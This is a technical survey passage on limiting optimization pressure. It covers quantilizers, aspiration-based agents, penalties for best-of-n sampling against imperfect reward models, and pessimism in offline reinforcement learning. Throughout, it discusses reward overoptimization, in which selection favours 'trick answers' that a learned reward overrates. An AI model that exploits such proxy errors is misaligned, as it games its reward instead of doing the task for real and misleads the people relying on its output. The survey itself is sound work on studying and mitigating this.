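The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that nobody can build, and the experiment produced a rude teacher rather than a catastrophe. The experiment also used a KL cap, which is looser than a quantilizer's limit on each plan. But both limits rely on the imitator assigning low enough probability to things people would never do.

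Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the remedy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns it. If three models give an action probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The imitator's probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. If the set contains the correct model, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real person would, so a quantilizer's 1/q bound would hold relative to that person. The drawback is that the imitator sometimes stops to ask for help, though in theory it will do so less often over time. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build this imitator for a large model.

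### The cost in performance

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that limiting the amount of optimization will probably reduce performance significantly, and that an easy way around this is unlikely. As an alternative, it discusses myopic training, in which developers train an agent to pursue only near-term results.

How much a quantilizer loses depends on how rare the useful outputs are. If quality is normally distributed and the scores are accurate, the top 0.1% of outputs average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the top millionth average 4.9. The stricter selection increases the gain over the mean by less than half but multiplies the possible harm by 1,000. In this case, capping the search sacrifices fairly little quality.

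The bound Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q limits good outputs as well as bad ones. If the trusted policy would write a valid proof of a difficult theorem once in a billion attempts, a 0.001-quantilizer has at most a one in a million chance of returning one. A quantilizer is useful when good outputs are much more common than disastrous ones, because q can then be small enough to find the good ones and still large enough to limit the disasters. If brilliant and disastrous outputs are equally rare, any q small enough to find the brilliant ones is too small to limit the disasters. The designer then needs a better trusted policy or a more reliable score, such as a proof checker.

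*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends measuring such trade-offs in conditions close to real use. A team could fairly easily measure how much useful work a quantilizer loses at several values of q. The benefit is much harder to measure because it consists mostly of preventing rare disasters.

### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

Quantilizers still prefer higher scores to lower ones. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* goes further and argues that AI systems should have no objective function to maximize. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) develop an algorithm for such agents. The user specifies a set of acceptable expected totals, such as ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each, and the agent plans to keep its expected totals within that set.

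In rough outline, when there is a single quantity, the agent first calculates the range of expected totals it can reach from each situation and after each action. It then freely chooses a candidate action and, if necessary, a second action to balance it. Suppose the target is 10, the candidate leads to an expected total of at least 12, and the second action leads to 6. The agent takes the candidate with probability two-thirds and the second with probability one-third, which gives an average of 10. It then sets a new target for the situation it reaches and repeats the process.

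Many plans can meet the same target, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest staying close to a default policy, or avoiding situations where a malfunction could make the environment very unpredictable. They advise against maximizing these criteria, since that could bring back the original problem, and suggest choosing partly at random instead.

For a fixed target, more computing helps the agent hit the target more accurately but gives it no reason to exceed it. This would have helped in the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, where answers scoring 3 had an average true value of 1.0 and answers scoring 12 only 0.3. A system that aimed for 3 could search through 1,024 answers without favoring one that scored 12. But someone has to know that 3 is a good target, and a bad answer that scores 3 would still pass. The method also guarantees only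 that the total meets the target on average, so single runs can miss it by a wide margin. The algorithm needs a model of the environment with known probabilities and a finite number of situations, none of which can recur. Unlike a quantilizer, it doesn't limit how much more often the agent takes a harmful action than a trusted policy would.

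## Which best-of-n methods hold up as n grows, and does their penalty grow?

Unlike plain best-of-n, a quantilizer can draw more samples without loosening its cap. Several newer methods for language models also set their safety margin separately from the amount of search, using the size of the scores or a measure of how unfamiliar each answer looks. None of them raises its penalty weight as n grows.

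### What best-of-n gains and loses with more samples

Huang and colleagues compare best-of-n with a *comparator*, any policy whose answers a designer would like to match. The *regret* is the comparator's average true reward minus that of best-of-n. It depends on ε, the reward model's root-mean-square error on the language model's typical answers, and on C, the comparator's coverage. C is larger when good answers are rarer, and it is 10 if the comparator picks evenly among the best tenth of the language model's answers.

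With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret of best-of-n is at most

C/n + ε√n.

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger set of draws is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparator's. The second term is the first section's Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the average error of selected answers. It rises with n because the density ratio can reach n.

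Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the regret grows at the rate of the rising term, even though good answers are fairly common, so a better proof could not remove that term. They also prove that for every n, some problem gives best-of-n a regret of at least about ε^(2/3), while the best any method can guarantee is about ε√C. If a better reward model cuts ε from 0.05 to 0.005, the best possible guarantee improves tenfold, but best-of-n's improves only 4.6-fold.

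Best-of-n does better when answers are either right or wrong. A comparator that picks evenly among the correct answers makes each of them exactly C times as likely, so best-of-n can come close to the ideal guarantee with n slightly above C. But the team still has to find that n, which differs from prompt to prompt.

### A penalty with no n in it

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative called InferenceTimePessimism. It looks for the distribution of answers that maximizes the average learned reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy.

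Let w(y) be the density ratio for answer y. Apart from a constant, the objective is the reference policy's average of w·r̂ − (β/2)·w², and w must average 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = (r̂ − z)/β, where z is whatever constant makes the average come out at 1. A density ratio cannot be negative, so the solution is

w(y) = max(0, (r̂(y) − z)/β).

The procedure never returns answers that score below z. Above z, an answer's weight increases linearly with its score.

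1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff z at which the weights of these answers average 1.
3. Calculate the largest weight any answer could have, W = (1 − z)/β.
4. Go through a second set of n answers one at a time, accept each with probability w/W, and return the first one accepted. If all n fail, return one more ordinary draw.

Suppose the first four answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.65 and the weights are 2.5, 1.5, 0 and 0. With β = 0.3, the cutoff drops to 0.33 and the third answer also gets some weight. With β = 0.02, only the top answer gets weight, as in best-of-n.

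The regret of this method is at most, again without constants,

ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

The middle term is the quality lost by staying too close to the reference policy, and the last is the damage from reward error. The best penalty is β = ε/√C, where the two terms are equal. It depends on how wrong the reward model is and how rare good answers are. n matters only because the method needs roughly 1/β samples to approximate its target distribution, and the same guarantee holds for every larger n.

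The table shows this calculation for a reward error of 0.05 and a coverage of 10. The best β is then 0.016, which requires at least 63 samples.

| n | Bound for best-of-n | β | Bound for InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.063 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 0.56 | 0.016 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 0.84 | 0.016 | 0.47 |
| 1,024 | 1.61 | 0.016 | 0.47 |

These figures leave out the constants, so they show how the bounds change with n but do not predict the actual regret. Restoring the theorem's logarithmic factor alone would raise the minimum from 63 samples to about 450.

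Best-of-n has nearly the same bound at 16 samples as at 256. With 16, it may not draw a good answer, and with 256, it is too likely to pick an answer that the reward model overrates. InferenceTimePessimism has no guarantee at n = 16 with β = 0.016, so the table uses 1/16, the smallest β that 16 samples can support. A team that moves from 16 samples to 64 could therefore lower its penalty. Beyond 64 samples, it has no reason to change the penalty.

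This seems to conflict with the union bound, whose penalty weight grows with n because best-of-n may return the candidate with the worst error. InferenceTimePessimism instead picks at random and makes no answer more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as it is under the reference policy. That factor is about 64 in the example, so the cap is much like that of a quantilizer with q = 1/64.

Huang and colleagues call the method "scaling-monotonic", but only its bound is guaranteed not to worsen as n grows. Its true reward can still fall if it starts out better than the bound. The best β depends on the error ε and the coverage C, which a team will rarely know for a given prompt. A team that knew only ε could set β = ε, which in the example weakens the bound from 0.47 to 0.71.

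### Why a KL penalty is weaker

Language-model training usually uses a KL divergence penalty, under which the optimal solution gives each answer a weight proportional to exp(r̂/β). Raising the score by a fixed amount therefore multiplies the weight, whereas under a chi-squared penalty it only adds to the weight.

Suppose 90% of a model's answers score 0.5, 10% are better and score 0.6, and one in a million is a trick answer that scores 1 but is worth nothing. With a chi-squared penalty and β = 0.02, selection multiplies the probabilities of these three groups by 0.5, 5.5 and 25.5. The better answers rise from 10% of outputs to 55%, and the trick answers from 1 in a million to about 26 in a million.

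A KL penalty with the same preference for 0.6 over 0.5 multiplies an answer's weight by 11 for every 0.1 of score. The trick answer scores 0.5 above the ordinary ones, so its weight is multiplied by 11⁵, or about 161,000, relative to theirs, and it makes up 7% of outputs. A stronger KL penalty could limit it to 26 in a million outputs, but the better answers would then make up only 18% of outputs instead of 55%.

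Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the density ratio between the policy and the reference model can reach about exp(1/β) under a KL penalty, compared with about 1 + 1/β when the penalty includes chi-squared. At β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. Unlike KL, chi-squared also directly measures how far the reward model's accuracy on reference outputs carries over to a new policy. They also prove that in some problems no choice of β gives a KL-regularized policy the guarantee that chi-squared provides.

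The same paper applies the idea to training with a one-line change to DPO that replaces the logarithm of the density ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. When the designer does not know the coverage, the recommended β is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of preference comparisons, so four times as much data halves the penalty.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes soft best-of-n, which applies KL regularization at deployment. The system draws n answers and picks one at random, giving higher-scoring answers a higher probability. A temperature sets how strongly the scores count, and near zero the method is ordinary best-of-n. At any fixed temperature, the outputs approach the KL-regularized solution as n grows, so their departure from the reference policy eventually stops growing.

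It may stop too late to help. In the example, with the temperature set to 0.042 to give the same factor of 11, the trick answer would keep becoming more common until n approached a million, then level off at about 7%. Similarly, Yu and colleagues suggest that another KL-based method improved little on best-of-n because best-of-n is already KL-regularized in effect, unless n grows exponentially.

### Does the chi-squared method win in practice?

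Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. Each method could use up to 8,192 answers per question. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with taking a single answer, while InferenceTimePessimism left it about the same. With the two largest reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%, and best-of-n did as well as InferenceTimePessimism or slightly better.

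This comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose its best β but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block point out that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better in these experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of samples needed. With InferenceTimePessimism, a team can raise n without first finding its best value, but still has to find β.

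Sriraman and Block also question average true reward as the measure of success and use win rate instead. They measure the reward model's error by e, the share of pairs of typical answers that it ranks in the wrong order. By the win-rate standard, best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, but its bound contains a term of about n·e. If the reward model gets one pair in 200 wrong, this term is 0.08 at n = 16 and above 5 at n = 1,024, where the bound guarantees nothing.

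The proposed remedy picks at random from the top 1/M of the answers, which replaces n·e with M·e + 1/n. With M = 16, the total falls from 0.14 at n = 16 to 0.08 at n = 1,024, so extra samples only improve the guarantee. The guarantee also has a term for the shortfall from never making an answer more than M times as likely, but that term does not depend on n.

They prove that, for win rate, InferenceTimePessimism can be worse than this rule by an arbitrarily large factor, even with the best β. This is probably because its weights depend on the gaps between scores, while win rate depends only on their order. If the better answers in the last example scored 0.501 instead of 0.6, a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.02 would hardly favour them, but a rule based on ranks would treat them the same as before.

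*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) replaces the single score with a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. It then computes a random mixture of the n answers that does as well as possible against its strongest rival. The guarantee depends on the preference model's error multiplied by a measure of coverage. For a faster version of the method, win rates barely changed with the strength of regularization. If this holds more widely, a penalty would need much less tuning.

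### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Unlike these methods, Yu and colleagues' penalty can distinguish between two answers with the same score. They call it *caution* because it reverses "curiosity" methods in reinforcement learning, which reward an agent for reaching situations that a trained network predicts badly.

The uncertainty u(y) is the squared error of the second network from the first section, which predicts the reward model's internal features. Yu and colleagues take these features after the reward model's first ten layers. They train the second network on up to 5,000 of the language model's answers to training questions, which requires no human ratings.

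Yu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a reward model from the open-source OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K but also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder problems, and on BigBench-Hard, whose reasoning tasks are mostly non-mathematical. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n up to 512, then the accuracy at n = 512, both in percent.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
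|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty reduced the drop in accuracy from 7.7 points to 1.5. The remaining drop means that accuracy peaked before n = 512, although Yu and colleagues describe it as rising monotonically with n. On BigBench-Hard, the combination still lost 7.5 points.

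They also varied the penalty's weight on GSM8K, expressed as a share of the combined score. A share of 0 means the reward model alone, 1 means the penalty alone, and 0.8 corresponds to λ = 4.

| Share given to the penalty | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| 0.6 | 81.5 | 80.2 |
| 0.8 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 79.8 |

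A share of 0.2 scores 2.6 points lower than a share of 0.8 at the peak and 8.5 points lower at n = 512. Of the tested values, 0.8 is the best in both columns, so in this experiment heavier search increased the loss from too small a penalty without changing which penalty was best. A team that tuned its penalty at a modest n might see little difference between the settings, choose a weak one and discover the mistake only after raising n.

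The experiment only partly tests whether the best weight changes with n. Each setting reaches its peak at its own n, and the table does not give the best weight at n = 16. The full curves suggest that weights of 0.6 to 0.8 work best at most values of n, and that using the penalty alone is slightly too cautious when n is small. The paper's appendix gives the weight in the main experiments as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. The main GSM8K results are close to the table's results for 0.8 and far from those for 0.2.

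### What the penalty's success says about the reward model

On two of the three tests, the penalty worked better without the reward model. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model's top-ranked answer out of 512 was correct only 1.7% of the time, down from 17.3% at a smaller n. Its highest scores were evidence that an answer was wrong. In the terms of Dorner and colleagues' ROC analysis, the slope at the lower left end of the curve was far below 1. No penalty weight makes such a score useful, so the best choice is to ignore it.

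The penalty may also have detected badly formatted answers, a simpler problem than reward error. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model strongly favoured a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format for the final number, while the penalty favoured a short, correct answer in the right format. They say that many answers to easy problems contain the right number but break the format, and that the penalty filters these out. A simple format check might have achieved some of the same gain.

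Other evidence also points to the reward model. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n also did badly on GSM8K with an OpenAssistant reward model, but larger reward models did not have this problem at n = 8,192. Yu and colleagues did not report the penalty's effect with a strong reward model. The penalty would have less to correct there and might discard good answers.

The results also depend on the quality of the uncertainty estimate. At n = 512 with a share of 0.8, accuracy was 81.0% when the predictor was trained to match the reward model's features and 74.9% when it was trained to match a random network. A more powerful predictor matched the features more closely but gave slightly worse results, apparently because it also predicted the features of unusual answers well and so no longer flagged them.

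Yu and colleagues support a fixed weight λ with a simplified theory. In it, the true reward depends on certain features of an answer, and the learned reward gets those right but also responds to irrelevant ones. If λ is large enough relative to the learned reward's response to irrelevant features, the expected loss compared with the best of the n answers stays below a limit, and neither that limit nor the required λ depends on n. A larger λ raises the limit, so the theory does not favour maximum caution.

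This theory does not explain the decline in the experiments, because it assumes normally distributed features, which makes the true reward of plain best-of-n keep rising with n. If the irrelevant features contribute as much variance to the score as the relevant ones, plain best-of-n gets 71% of the best achievable reward at every n. The penalized method's share approaches 100%, so the theory predicts that both methods' rewards rise and the gap between them widens.

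### Setting caution prompt by prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust caution to each prompt's distribution of rewards. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that, for small u, the share of answers with rewards within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ), where κ measures how heavy the tail is.

Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" to mean that many answers score close to the maximum. In the earlier discussion of reward errors, it meant that a few values lie extremely far from the rest, which is impossible when scores stop at 1. About 79% of answers score within 0.1 of the maximum when κ = 10, 10% when κ = 1, and one in 10 billion when κ = 0.1.

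Their argument is that when many answers score near the top, preferring the very highest gains little and exposes the system to reward error. When high scores are rare, the system needs a strong preference to find them at all. Best-of-Tails therefore moves between soft best-of-n and a chi-squared rule. For each prompt, it takes the K highest scores, where K is the square root of n, and estimates κ from how close they come to 1 compared with the next score down. It then sets

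α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where α = 1 gives soft best-of-n, α = 2 gives the chi-squared rule, and κ₀ is usually the median κ over all prompts.

A single suspiciously high score can also trigger caution. Suppose the best of 16 answers scores 0.95 and the next four score 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. The estimate of κ is 0.61, and with κ₀ = 0.1 the method is cautious, at α = 1.86. If the top score were 0.54 instead, κ would be 0.05 and α would be 1.34. But with 1,024 answers the estimate averages over the top 32, so the same outlier would add only about 0.07 to κ. The formula doesn't make caution grow with n, and the caution caused by a single outlier shrinks as n grows.

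Hsu and colleagues tested three language models and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, sampling up to 1,024 answers per question. They report that accuracy under best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically rose and then fell as n grew. Accuracy under InferenceTimePessimism did not fall, but it stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than InferenceTimePessimism and did not decline later.

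InferenceTimePessimism may look more cautious than it is because Hsu and colleagues write its weights as proportional to r̂, without the cutoff z. For the four answers that scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, this gives the last two a combined 32% chance of being chosen, however small the penalty. With the cutoff and β = 0.1, they are never chosen. If the experiments used the version without a cutoff, that would help explain why the method stopped improving.

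Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 samples, that the formula for α is a heuristic, and that scores that fall in several clusters can distort it. Trick answers could easily form such a cluster. Using the median as κ₀ also makes caution relative, so half of all prompts get an α above 1.5 and half get less, however good or poor the reward model is.

### What each method keeps fixed

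| Method | What the designer fixes | What adapts | What a larger n does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Nothing except n | Nothing | Loosens the cap |
| Soft best-of-n | Temperature | Nothing | Approaches the KL solution, which may be far away |
| Random pick from the top 1/M | M | Score needed to qualify | Locates the top fraction more precisely |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β | Cutoff z for each prompt | Approximates the target distribution better |
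| Caution penalty | λ | Deduction for each answer | Adds stranger candidates, with larger deductions |
| Best-of-Tails | Temperature and κ₀ | α for each prompt | Makes the estimate of κ less noisy |

The caution penalty comes closest to a margin that grows with search, but its deductions grow only if the new high-scoring answers are unfamiliar to the predictor. The penalized score is itself a learned proxy, so a large enough search will favor answers that the reward model overrates and that are familiar to the predictor. Yu and colleagues tested the penalty only up to n = 512, and their theory assumes that the uncertainty estimate is accurate for every answer.

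InferenceTimePessimism and the top-1/M rule work without identifying individual bad answers, so their guarantees hold at any large n. But like quantilizers, they also limit how often rare good answers are chosen. A designer could apply the penalty first and then pick at random from the answers with the top 1/M of penalized scores. Yu and colleagues tried a similar combination of their penalty and chi-squared sampling on GSM8K, and found it about as stable as the penalty alone.

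## What does offline reinforcement learning show about how large a penalty should be?

InferenceTimePessimism applies an idea from *offline reinforcement learning* to text. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from a fixed dataset, without being able to try anything out. For example, a hospital might want to learn a treatment policy from old patient records. Each record lists a patient's condition (the state), the treatment (the action) and how well the patient did (the reward).

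Suppose the records cover ten treatments. One has an average benefit of 1, and doctors gave it to 100 patients. The other nine do nothing, and doctors tried each on a single patient. Results for individual patients vary with a standard deviation of 1. The treatment with the best average result is a useless one about 79% of the time, because at least one of the nine single patients usually does better by chance than the 100 patients did on average. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) uses a similar example to show why an agent that trusts raw averages tends to pick actions with little data behind them.

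A penalty of λ/√N, where N is the number of patients, mostly fixes this. With λ = 2, the penalty is 0.2 for the good treatment and 2 for each of the nine useless ones, and the agent picks a useless one only about 2% of the time. With 900 useless treatments, it would pick one almost 90% of the time, and λ would have to rise to about 3.4 to bring that back down to 2%. As with the union bound earlier, λ has to grow with the number of options, but slowly.

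The problem is worse when the agent makes a series of decisions. It estimates an action's value as the immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards, so each estimate contains the inflated maximum from the next step. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) measured how large these errors can get. A common precaution is to train several value networks and use the lowest estimate. On one dataset, doing this with two networks overestimated a simulated hopping robot's return by 3.7 million, and using 20 networks still overestimated it by 24,000. The best policies for that robot earned about 3,600. An offline agent cannot discover such mistakes through practice, as an online agent soon would.

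### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang's remedy works backwards from the last of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Estimate each action's value from the data, as the reward plus the value already calculated for the next state.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ that is at least as large as the error in that estimate.
3. Limit the result to the possible range, from zero to the number of steps left.
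4. Pick the action with the highest result, and record that result as the value of the state.

For a single decision, the proof that this works takes one line. Let μ(a) be the true value of action a and μ̂(a) its estimate. Let a* be the best action and â the one the agent picks. If no estimate is off by more than its penalty, then

μ(â) ≥ μ̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ μ̂(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2Γ(a*).

The middle inequality holds because the agent picked the action with the highest penalized estimate. The agent therefore loses at most 2Γ(a*), however little it knows about the other actions. Over H steps, Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. A dataset can have large gaps without harming the result, as long as it covers one good policy well. Excessive caution weakens the guarantee, since doubling every penalty doubles the loss that the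 bound allows.

The size of the penalty is easiest to see when rewards and transitions depend linearly on d known features. The penalty is then β times a measure of how unusual an action's features are in the data, with

β = c·d·H·√log(2dHK/ξ).

K is the number of recorded episodes, ξ is the tolerated probability of failure, and c is a constant that the theorem does not specify. The formula includes H, the number of steps in the task, because a wrong prediction about the next state can distort the value of everything that follows. With d = 10, K = 1,000 and ξ = 5%, lengthening the task from 10 to 100 steps makes β 10.7 times as large, while making ξ 100 times smaller for the 10-step task raises β by only 14%. If the data cover the best policy well, the bound on the loss is proportional to H²/√K, ignoring d and the logarithm, so a task ten times as long would need about 10,000 times as much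 data for the same bound on the total loss.

The agent can use the same β whether it compares 16 actions or a million, because the penalty has to cover the errors of all possible actions at once. Covering all of them raises the penalty through d. In the hospital example, every treatment would need its own feature, so d would grow with the number of treatments. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) shows that the factor d is unnecessary when an agent can count how often each action appears in each state in its data. It uses a penalty of order H/√n, where n is that count.

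Someone still has to choose c. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022), which deals with sequences of medical decisions, found in a toy example that the results of pessimistic value iteration depend heavily on c.

### How conservative Q-learning sets its weight

While training the value network, Kumar and colleagues' conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions the agent would currently choose and raises the values of actions in the data. This avoids estimating uncertainty directly. A weight α sets the strength of both adjustments.

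Kumar and colleagues prove that this amounts to maximizing the return estimated from the data, minus a penalty. The penalty is α/(1−γ) times the amount by which average coverage exceeds one. Coverage compares the learned policy with the policy that collected the data, and is the same measure that InferenceTimePessimism penalizes. The discount factor γ sets how much less each later step counts, and 1/(1−γ) is the *effective horizon*, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

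This suggests why a fixed weight can be enough. As selection goes from as strict as best-of-16 to as strict as best-of-1,024, the deduction grows 70-fold. Kumar and colleagues' bound on the error from limited data grows almost eightfold, because it increases only with the square root of coverage. An α large enough for the milder policy is therefore more than large enough for the stricter one. The argument assumes that the data-collecting policy sometimes takes every action the learned policy takes, and that the errors are random noise in the data.

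The theory also gives a minimum α that makes the estimated value a lower bound. This minimum is proportional to the effective horizon and inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. In their Atari experiments, Kumar and colleagues set α by hand, using 4 with 1% of the available data and 1 with 10%. The square-root rule would have lowered α from 4 to about 1.3.

For simulated robots, the method adjusts α during training. The designer chooses a target τ for the gap between the values of the agent's preferred actions and those of the actions in the data. α rises when the gap exceeds τ and falls when the gap is smaller. With τ = 2, α sometimes reached the millions and some values fell to about −1 million. With τ = 10, values learned from human demonstrations sometimes diverged above 1 million. A target of 5 worked on those datasets, and the researchers could tell this from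 the predicted values, without running the robot. Adjusting α during training worked better than fixing it at 5 on all eight tasks in their comparison. On one maze task, it raised the average return from 0.21 to 0.53.

The self-adjusting penalty weight α grows under optimization, but its growth depends on a symptom (values far above those of familiar actions) rather than on the amount of computation. A developer could use a similar signal when raising n in best-of-n, although high scores there may also mean that the search found better answers.

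### MOPO and the effective horizon

In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) train a simulator on the data and then train the agent inside it. At each step, the agent receives the reward minus λ·u, where u is a bound on the simulator's error for that state and action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this as the generic form of an uncertainty penalty.

The theoretical weight follows from what an error can cost. If the simulator predicts the wrong next state, the agent misjudges all the rewards after it, which are worth at most r_max/(1−γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward. The theory therefore sets

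λ = γ·r_max/(1−γ).

With r_max = 1, λ is 9 when γ = 0.9 and 99 when γ = 0.99. If rewards can be as low as −r_max, λ must be twice as large under the paper's definition of the simulator's error. The guarantee has the same form as Jin and colleagues'. The agent does at least as well as any other policy, minus 2λ times the total simulator error that the other policy would encounter.

In their main experiments, Yu, Thomas and colleagues used weights between 0.5 and 5. They replaced the bound u with the simulator's predicted standard deviation, so these weights are not directly comparable to 99. They chose the weights by comparing the final performance of the trained agents, which a hospital could not do without trying the policies on patients.

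The penalty mattered most when the agent had to go beyond its data. One task was to make a simulated cheetah jump, using only data from running. The average return was 4,017 with the penalty and −981 without it, although the runs without it varied enormously. On a standard running task with mixed data, the average return was 6,406 with the penalty and 6,409 without it.

### What happens when the weight varies

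Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) later tested a wider range of weights in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They built NEUBAY, an agent with no uncertainty penalty, then added one. They scaled the uncertainty so that λ is the deduction for an action of average uncertainty. The table shows average scores on four groups of simulated robot tasks, leaving out Adroit and AntMaze tasks on which the agent scored zero.

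| Tasks | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

No single penalty weight (λ) suits every dataset. On one hopping dataset of medium quality, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, but heavy penalties clearly hurt performance on six of eight low-quality datasets. The comparison also favours λ = 0, because the researchers tuned the agent's other settings without a penalty and kept those settings when they added one.

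CQL and MOPO are no longer among the best methods. Ni and colleagues list average scores on the D4RL locomotion tasks of 61.6 for CQL, 70.3 for MOPO, and 80.1 for NEUBAY. But VIPO, a newer method that still uses pessimism, has the highest score, at 83.6.

### Choosing caution at deployment

All these methods fix the amount of caution during training. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train one network that can give a lower bound on an action's value at any confidence level. For a bound that should hold with probability 1 − δ, the penalty is proportional to

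√(log(1/δ)/n),

where n is how often the action appears in the data in that state.

Suppose action A has an estimated value of 0.6 from 25 records, and action B has 0.4 from 400. If the penalty is exactly this square root, A has the higher value after the penalty at 50% confidence (0.43 against 0.36), but B has the higher value at 99% confidence (0.29 against 0.17). The same network can therefore support bold or cautious behaviour, depending on the confidence level chosen.

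During deployment, Hong and colleagues' agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of δ, giving more weight to those whose value estimates best fit the rewards and states it has seen so far. They report that this beat existing conservative methods on several tasks with discrete actions. The agent's caution can rise or fall depending on whether its estimates have been too high or too low, but more search would not in itself change how cautious it is.

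An agent that plans at deployment can also change its caution without retraining. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) first trained an agent in varied environments where mistakes do little harm, such as simulators. When the agent enters a new environment where failure could do serious harm, it plans to avoid actions that could lead to disaster. In driving, balancing, running and object-handling tasks, it earned more reward with fewer failures than agents that used other adaptation methods.

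In *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023), a planner succeeded only 58% of the time on a task where strong gusts of wind at random times made a risky plan likely to fail. Raising the planner's risk penalty increased its success rate to as much as 96%, but with a very high penalty the agent only moved slowly and earned less. This penalty is for the risk from the wind's randomness, which no amount of data would remove.

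*Wall Street Tree Search* (2022) is closer to the chatbot case because it changes how a transformer, the type of network behind language models, searches for plans. It penalizes plans that pass through states where the model's predictions are uncertain, and has a setting for risk aversion. *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* (2021), which uses a similar planner, suggests setting the penalty's weight according to how much risk is acceptable.

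### The case for adapting instead of penalizing

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, object that conservative methods are sensitive to the exact degree of caution and can produce very poor policies. They argue that a Bayesian agent would treat gaps in the data as uncertainty about which environment it is in. Its best policy would then depend on everything it had seen since deployment, because each observation helps narrow down the possible environments.

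Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and all the data come from it. The agent then gets 100 plays. An agent with a large enough penalty never tries the second machine. Their Bayesian agent tries it briefly and then commits to the better of the two.

Suppose the second machine is equally likely to pay out 20% or 80% of the time, and ten plays are enough to find out which. If it pays out 20% of the time, the agent loses 3 payouts on average by trying it. If it pays out 80% of the time, the agent gains 30 on average. Trying the second machine therefore adds an average of 13.5 payouts to the 50 that the first machine would give.

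With only one play, the second machine would be worth exactly as much as the first, so trying it would bring no gain. Adaptation also requires the agent to see its true reward after each play. A chatbot that picks the best of 1,024 answers typically gives one answer and sees only the learned reward. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for adaptive policies only for systems that will keep improving through interaction.

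NEUBAY extends the slot-machine idea to robots. It trains 100 simulators on the same data, picks one at random for each practice run, and gives the agent a memory so it can work out which kind of environment it faces. Removing the penalty lets values become inflated again, and Ni and colleagues control this with unusually long practice runs. Each run ends with an estimate of the rewards still to come, which is where most of the inflation arises. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has 95% of its full weight after 5 simulated steps, but only 8% after 256.

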